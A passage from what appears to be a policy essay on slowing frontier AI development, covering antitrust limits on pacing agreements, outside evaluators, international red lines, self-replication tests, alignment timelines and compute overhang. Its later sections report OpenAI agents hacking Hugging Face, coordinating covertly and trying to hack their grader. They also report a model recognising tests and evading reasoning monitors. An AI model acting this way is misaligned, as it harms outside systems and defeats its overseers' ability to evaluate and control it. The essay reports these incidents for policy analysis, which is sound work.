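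OpenAI slowed down too. It halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". It later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models that month. So companies can slow down for a time without an agreement. But each of the two companies chose when to slow down and can choose when to speed up again, so neither can count on the other to wait.

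### When rivals agree to slow down

American competition law makes the obvious remedy, an agreement among companies that they will all wait, legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose, and anyone it injures can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products.

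A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. Alignment researchers argue that the race to build AI is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, because that is a question for Congress.

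The rule has a sensible purpose. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said they had used it to delay the solution. They settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could misuse a pacing agreement in a similar way, by claiming to be cautious when their aim is to spend less on research or keep prices high.

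The president's support doesn't make such an agreement legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because federal officials knew of the scheme and encouraged it. The AI companies that signed the White House accord can probably meet to write safety standards, as firms in many industries do, but they should be careful about discussing release dates.

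There are several ways around the antitrust problem. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, because the Sherman Act's ban on agreements doesn't cover individual restraint. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, though that doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress can grant a narrow exemption, or let officials approve agreements that they supervise. During the 2020 pandemic, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision.

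The simplest way to slow development is a law that sets the same limit for every company. Companies then don't need to agree on anything, because each is only obeying the law. This also addresses the fear that one of them will cheat. These advantages may be why Amodei included waiting periods and capability limits in his principles for legislation instead of asking rivals to sign a contract. The obstacle is then political, because President Trump has said he won't stifle the technology, and he could veto a bill.

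### Companies setting their own pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and thinks the current race between lightly regulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to giving the head of the leading company so much influence over the rules. New technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change which directions are profitable.

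The leading company can have selfish reasons to favour a slowdown, because it stays in front if every company slows by the same amount. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that they need not fear being overtaken, but a company mainly trying to protect its position would want the same thing.

Amodei's proposals are a partial answer. They would apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors but exempt smaller developers, whereas a company trying to keep out newcomers would prefer rules that are expensive for small firms. They would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei accepts the central point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

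Karpf made the objection in September, before Amodei published his legislative principles, but the principles don't fully answer it. Anthropic knows far more about its models than Congress does, and a company that drafts a rule can choose a version it can already meet easily. The limits on capability are the most vulnerable to this because the agency would probably depend on companies for its measurements. Legislators could reduce the danger by hiring their own specialists and consulting researchers who don't work for the companies.

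OpenAI's position is closer to what Karpf fears. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh observes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Pachocki also favours binding rules, so the company's leaders may not all agree.

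Amodei's rivals were warmer towards the general idea of pacing than towards legislation. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay within hours, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. After the November essay, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A company loses no money by supporting pacing in principle, but it might lose billions of dollars if a government agency could block its next model.

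### What outside evaluators can see and report

Amodei's plan depends on outsiders being able to find faults, report them and get the company to act. There has been some progress. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and published its account in August 2026, and Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. An evaluator inside a company can read documents and follow a training run as it happens, instead of relying on what the company chooses to share.

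Reporting is more difficult because some of the evidence is secret for good reasons. A full description of a dangerous capability could help criminals, and details of a training method could help competitors. Anthropic therefore redacted the published version of its August 2026 risk report. Readers of that version can't tell whether a missing passage hides a trade secret or a weakness in the argument. An evaluator who has read the whole text can say whether the missing evidence supports the company's conclusion and whether the redactions are reasonable. But this only helps if the evaluator can disagree in public without the company editing what they say.

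Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

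Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers might have good reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something their employer was entitled to protect. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the rules allowed, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the details private. Whichever side is right, other employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and aren't sure what they may tell METR, will probably say less.

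Existing law offers limited protection to employees who speak candidly to outside evaluators. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company. As passed, it doesn't include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. A law on embedded evaluators could close this gap by giving them the right to question staff in private and forbidding companies to punish honest answers. Companies could write the same terms into their contracts with evaluators now.

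Even an evaluator who sees everything may not be able to make a company act. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees and have a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had underestimated some problems and not forced the bank to fix others quickly enough. Unlike the bank's supervisors, METR has no legal powers over Anthropic or OpenAI.

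## The case for starting with shared science, red lines and dialogue

A government that doubts AI could escape human control has little reason to accept MIRI's inspectors or Amodei's waiting periods. Some researchers therefore want to begin with the evidence. They expect states to accept binding limits only after agreeing on what the danger is, how to measure it and which outcomes nobody wants. They think scientists can build much of that agreement before diplomats start negotiating. This work is compatible with stronger measures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, signed the 2023 pause letter and are central to most of the scientific efforts.

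### A common body of evidence

When governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they didn't agree on the technical facts about AI. The countries at the summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, told China Daily that the original idea was "to build a shared evidence base" for governments' decisions. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February.

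More than 100 experts reviewed published research for the report. Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated a member of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel comments on technical points, but the experts decide what the report contains. In the UN's climate assessments, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. Panel members don't endorse any policy, so two governments can accept the same finding about AI-driven cyberattacks and still want different remedies.

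This approach is complicated by what the report describes as an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests don't reliably show how a model will behave in the real world. According to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, some tests are too narrow, and some models have already seen the test material in training. Governments that want a common measure of danger would have to rely on tests like these. Even with better evidence, they would still have to decide how much proof to wait for. If they act early, their precautions may turn out to be useless, but if they wait for certainty, they may be too late.

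The UN set up its own scientific panel in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that it gives every country the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He still wanted countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and safeguards. He asked for the safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

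Chinese and Western experts can share an account of AI risk that differs from MIRI's. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) was led by Chinese experts and one from Cambridge. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks, and says people don't yet understand what could trigger a catastrophe. It calls for dangerous systems to be tested before release and for countries to coordinate their checks. But a government could accept everything in the report and still have no strong reason to halt development.

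### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

In October 2023 Bengio and Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, beginning in Oxford. The requests that came out of the later ones became more demanding in some respects:

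| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, national registration of large training runs, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proof from developers to their own governments that systems won't cross the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Legally binding thresholds for hacking ability that trigger testing and delay a model's release |

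Yao signed the first three statements, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell all signed the London statement, calling for thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026)). So prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed binding limits, though their signatures don't commit the Chinese government.

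The meetings also give scientists access to officials. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That account comes from FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the dialogues, and doesn't mention any promise by the officials.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. Singapore brought scientists together in 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on which safety problems most need work. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the latest version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance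 and Huawei. Contributors who work on alignment or related tests included Russell, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind.

The consensus calls for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information. The consensus leaves out policy, which probably made it easier for people from rival companies and countries to agree.

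### What a red line is

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN. They define a red line as a specific, internationally agreed prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A red line can restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, or what developers may build, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission. Both kinds differ from a compute threshold, which applies regardless of what a model does.

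More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Bengio, Russell, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Yao, Zhang, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also signed, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai. But the call gives only examples of red lines and doesn't endorse any of them, so a researcher at a frontier company could sign without opposing anything the company was doing.

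The example red lines don't include superintelligence, which might do enormous harm without crossing any of these narrower lines. A ban on unauthorised self-improvement would partly cover it, because a developer might well break that ban on the way to superintelligence.

The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for one in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

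### Self-replication as a test case

The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). This red line also covers a system creating new systems at least as capable as itself. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know exactly when a system had crossed it.

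*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests starting with one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then narrowing the gap between them. An engineer who tells an AI agent to start ten copies of itself on the company's servers has approved those copies. A model that sends its own files to an outside server and starts running there without permission has crossed the line. The case is less clear when an agent with general permission to manage its company's computers starts an extra copy of itself to finish a job sooner. A regulator could settle this by requiring approval for a stated number of copies on named machines. A system would then cross the line as soon as a copy beyond that number, or on any other machine, began to run.

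A ban on AI systems copying themselves is easier to define than a ban on seeking power, another of the Beijing red lines. Copying involves identifiable steps, but a system might acquire more computing power just to do what its user asked.

The definition above covers what a system does, while the Beijing wording covers what it is able to do. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The agents made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The researchers said the systems had crossed the red line, but they had told the agents to copy themselves and put the necessary files within reach. Casper and Mindermann cite this work among several studies that offer early evidence about particular skills but do not show that current systems could escape human control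 altogether.

On a strict reading of the Beijing statement, developers had already crossed the line by the end of 2024. Banning the ability to self-replicate could also outlaw ordinary coding agents, which routinely copy files and start programs. Banning only actual self-replication would avoid this, but inspectors might discover a breach only after copies had spread. Negotiators could instead choose a standard test in which a model has to get past normal security, find a computer and start a copy of itself there. They would also have to decide what success rate counted as crossing the line.

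The organisers of the Global Call propose that national regulators license and audit advanced systems, and that an international body like the nuclear inspectorate write the auditing methods and check the results. IDAIS would require developers to show convincingly that a system would not cross a red line. The OECD article says developers of current language models probably can't do that.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never copies itself without permission. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests only 5% of the time. If users later ran a million similar tasks, about 3,000 unauthorised copies would still be consistent with the test results. To reduce that to one copy, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. These estimates hold only if the model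 doesn't behave better when it recognises a test and nobody is searching for prompts that make it misbehave.

The article argues that developers should still have to meet a high standard of proof, as nuclear plant operators do, even if nobody yet knows how to meet it. If nobody does, the red line would stop developers from releasing new frontier models until the science improved, so an agreement that began as a short list of prohibitions could become something close to a halt.

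Nobody currently has the authority to rule on whether an AI system has crossed a red line. The Beijing scientists also proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, no international body could decide whether they had crossed that line.

### Safety research that rivals can share

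Governments sometimes fear that joint research on AI safety will help a rival, and they have some reason to, since safety methods can also make models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at four dangers. A joint project might advance AI everywhere, help a rival to catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They applied these concerns to four areas of research:

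| Area | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm how much computation a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A company's actual security measures |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | Computing clusters that could also train dangerous models |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of hacking ability, or prompts that bring out a model's full abilities |

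Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. A verification method can be limited to confirming a claim that one side has already made, so it needn't reveal anything new. The Open Skies Treaty used this principle, letting countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. A rival might still build a way to fake compliance into a method, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find flaws in them. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though governments may try to shape them to favour their own companies.

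In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves might also be a good candidate for sharing.

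Bucknall and colleagues don't assess methods for training aligned systems. Those methods may be harder to share because they can also improve a developer's product. The research they found easiest to share would therefore do more to help countries check compliance with an agreement than to solve alignment.

Some governments have created institutes to do this kind of technical work. In November 2024 several of them, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, formed an international network. In an early joint exercise, institutes tried out shared tests using British and Singaporean software. The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. If institutes test models in the same way, one country can use another's results.

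China isn't a member of the network, but Chinese organisations have set up a counterpart. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees this as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems. Some members of both groups met in Singapore. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed to the 2026 consensus, as did researchers from a Chinese government think tank, but nobody from the US government is listed as a contributor. The Global Call suggests that the network could help to check compliance with red lines, though the network has no legal power to make a company give it access.

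### Do soft commitments delay binding ones?

Critics fear that signed statements and company safety frameworks take the place of real limits while models keep improving. A government that signs a statement can tell voters it has acted, and a company that publishes a framework can tell legislators they don't need a law.

Casper and Mindermann report that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when a model crossed an earlier threshold. The companies may have learned that the old threshold was badly chosen, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the reason or the threshold had become inconvenient.

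The Singapore Consensus itself acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods aren't enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. In those cases, the world mainly lacked a way to make companies act on the science it already shared.

Supporters reply that arms control also began with scientists' meetings. In 1957 about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. This meeting led to the Pugwash conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later agreements, and describes IDAIS as a similar effort.

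Other causes also contributed to the 1963 test ban, which came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments. Shared science was also less stable than its supporters might hope. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed in Geneva on a system for detecting nuclear tests, and negotiations began that autumn. Within months the Americans presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

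That treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting. An AI treaty that took as long after the Bletchley summit would come in 2029, which is too late if superintelligence arrives as soon as Christiano and Kokotajlo think it might.

### Effects on governments and companies

The clearest change so far is in what Chinese leaders say. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the 2026 conference President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It was Xi's first known mention of such AI risks, but DigiChina's *Forum* warns that China's leaders may not mean the same thing by "loss of control" as alignment researchers do. They may be at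 least as concerned with preserving human judgement and power as with faults inside the model. Foreign scientists also can't take all the credit for the change, because China's leaders have their own advisers. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and later warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control.

The American president has been more hostile to international rules. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)), although his government agreed to a dialogue with China that month. Many other governments have different priorities from the scientists. In consultations before a 2026 UN meeting on AI, governments were the only group that ranked help with building their own capacity first,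 while most other groups ranked safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Changes in conduct are harder to find. The Seoul commitments did lead companies to write and publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed similar voluntary promises in late 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a red line between the two leading AI powers, but neither wanted to give AI that decision anyway, and the agreement included no inspections. There is no clear case of a company or government stopping or delaying a model because of an IDAIS statement, the Singapore Consensus or the Global Call.

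## How much time alignment needs and whether a slowdown would supply it

Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk from AI, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. Others, such as Erdil, think it is too early to pause. Nobody has calculated either figure. Amodei presents his as a belief, and Scher and colleagues say they "will not fully defend" their claim that developers are not on track to solve alignment.

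The size of the slowdown needed also depends on how close dangerous AI is. If it is T years away at the current pace and alignment needs E years more than that, development has to slow to T/(T + E) of its current speed.

| Time left at the current pace | Speed that gives 2 extra years | Speed that gives 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 5% |
| 2 years | 50% | 9% |
| 14 years | 88% | 41% |

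Someone who thinks dangerous AI is two years away, and that two extra years would be enough, should want development at half speed. Waiting periods and capability limits might achieve that within the United States. But if China is six months behind, American companies moving at half speed would lose their lead after a year. So even a two-year delay requires China to slow down too, whether by agreement or because it can't get enough chips. Twenty extra years would require a near halt lasting five American presidential terms, and it is hard to see how anything short of a treaty with inspections could achieve that. Someone who expects alignment to be ready in time would instead put effort into research and monitoring, and perhaps into preparing to slow down if that expectation proved wrong.

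Governments don't have to set the length of a slowdown in advance. MIRI's halt and Pachocki's limits would both last until researchers reached a goal, so a wrong estimate would mean the restrictions lasted longer or shorter than expected, but wouldn't affect whether it was safe to lift them. The estimate still matters politically, because a government that expected a two-year slowdown might not accept one that lasted twenty.

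### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Developers can't train a powerful system on every situation it will face, so they need its good behaviour to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional ones. On one test its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test raised scores on that test but didn't improve results on separate audits.

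The results support Amodei's view that researchers can learn a lot from existing models. But seven months later Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over and Lindsey was describing what often happens. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over, and they would need to before trusting a system where one failure could be fatal.

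Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But according to OpenAI's report on its testing (the system card), the newer model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quoted these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

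An unchanged score on safety tests is less reassuring if the new model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 30% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave 7% of the time. If its successor recognises 65% of tests and also misbehaves in 7% of them, it misbehaves in 20% of ordinary tasks. In this invented example, the new model misbehaves twice as often but gets the same score. A slower pace of development would give researchers more time between models to design tests that models can't recognise.

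More fundamentally, MIRI's researchers want decades because they expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, one or two more years of experiments on today's models won't be enough, because those experiments will miss the most important problems. But researchers couldn't observe those problems during a halt either. They would have to work them out largely from theory, and MIRI's own theoretical work has been slow.

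### The attack on Hugging Face

In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents then did something similar during a cybersecurity test. Thousands of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to do well on the test. Amodei notes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

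Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra's personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

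The attack shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, which a test of a single model could easily miss. It doesn't show how many years researchers would need to prevent this. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so an optimist can see it as an early failure that developers learn from. Amodei worries that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic and other companies have had similar, less severe incidents.

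OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). So a company can gain some time after a scare. But stronger safeguards mostly make it harder for agents to escape or do damage, and a developer could add them without knowing how to stop agents from trying to cheat.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

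Kaplan argues that uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The best outside evidence on how close such self-improvement is comes from METR's study of Anthropic, Kaplan's company. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

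METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic made two years of progress in one year, AI's help would account for almost ten months of the extra year of progress.

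Slowing Anthropic to half its present speed would therefore only return it to its earlier pace. Further acceleration would shorten the remaining time. Suppose dangerous AI was four years away at the old pace, which makes it two years away at twice that pace. If the pace doubles again after one year, developers will cover the remaining half of the distance in six months. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

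The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. It covers tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

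Still, opinion has moved quickly. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

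In November METR still thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Some specialists hadn't expected this. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

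Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

Faster coding may do little to speed up research as a whole, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it five times faster, the project still takes 76% as long as before. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Either something changed within weeks or the company was using a looser standard, and both statements come from the company itself.

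### Whether safety research speeds up too

Faster AI research is less alarming if AI speeds up alignment research by the same amount. METR's latest tests give some reason to doubt that it will. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the tasks that models can complete and added more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

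Reinforcement learning works best when developers can score results automatically. They can do this for much capabilities research, where a new method either raises a model's test scores or doesn't. Alignment research often can't be scored this way, since a model may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 1.2 times faster, dangerous AI that was two years away would arrive in one. Alignment researchers would get 1.2 years' worth of work done before then, instead of two.

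A slowdown can correct this imbalance if it holds back capabilities research more than alignment research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait is designed to do. The effect also depends on how companies use the time. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does include a snapshot of how the company allocates computing power, and says the company wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how much of any extra time would go to safety.

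### What the forecasts imply

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The forecasters who wrote the update now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast isn't independent confirmation of findings like METR's.

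Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. That leaves about 14 years, and a researcher who thinks alignment needs 20 years beyond that could get them by slowing development to 41% of its current speed. Someone who expects dangerous AI in one year would have to slow development to 33% to gain just two more years. So two people can disagree widely about how hard alignment is and still want similar restrictions, because they also disagree about how much time is left.

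Erdil's forecast makes it reasonable to wait for more evidence, but not to put off preparation until the 2030s, because he gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 and a treaty might take four years to negotiate. If the AI Futures Project is right, a treaty that took four years would come too late, and only measures that companies or a single government could adopt within months would gain any time.

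### When a pause ends in a jump

A common objection to a pause is that chips and ideas would keep accumulating during it. When it ended, developers could immediately train a far more powerful model, and society would face one large jump instead of several small steps. Researchers call the unused potential an overhang. Sam Altman made a version of this argument in February 2023, writing in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that building AI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

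The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that better methods make a given amount of computation three times as effective each year. If both trends continued, the largest possible training run would become 7.5 times as effective every year. The first run after a pause would then exceed the last one before it by these amounts:

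| What stops | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 56 times | About 24,000 times |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 9 times | 243 times |
| Training runs and better methods | 6 times | 98 times |
| All of these | No increase | No increase |

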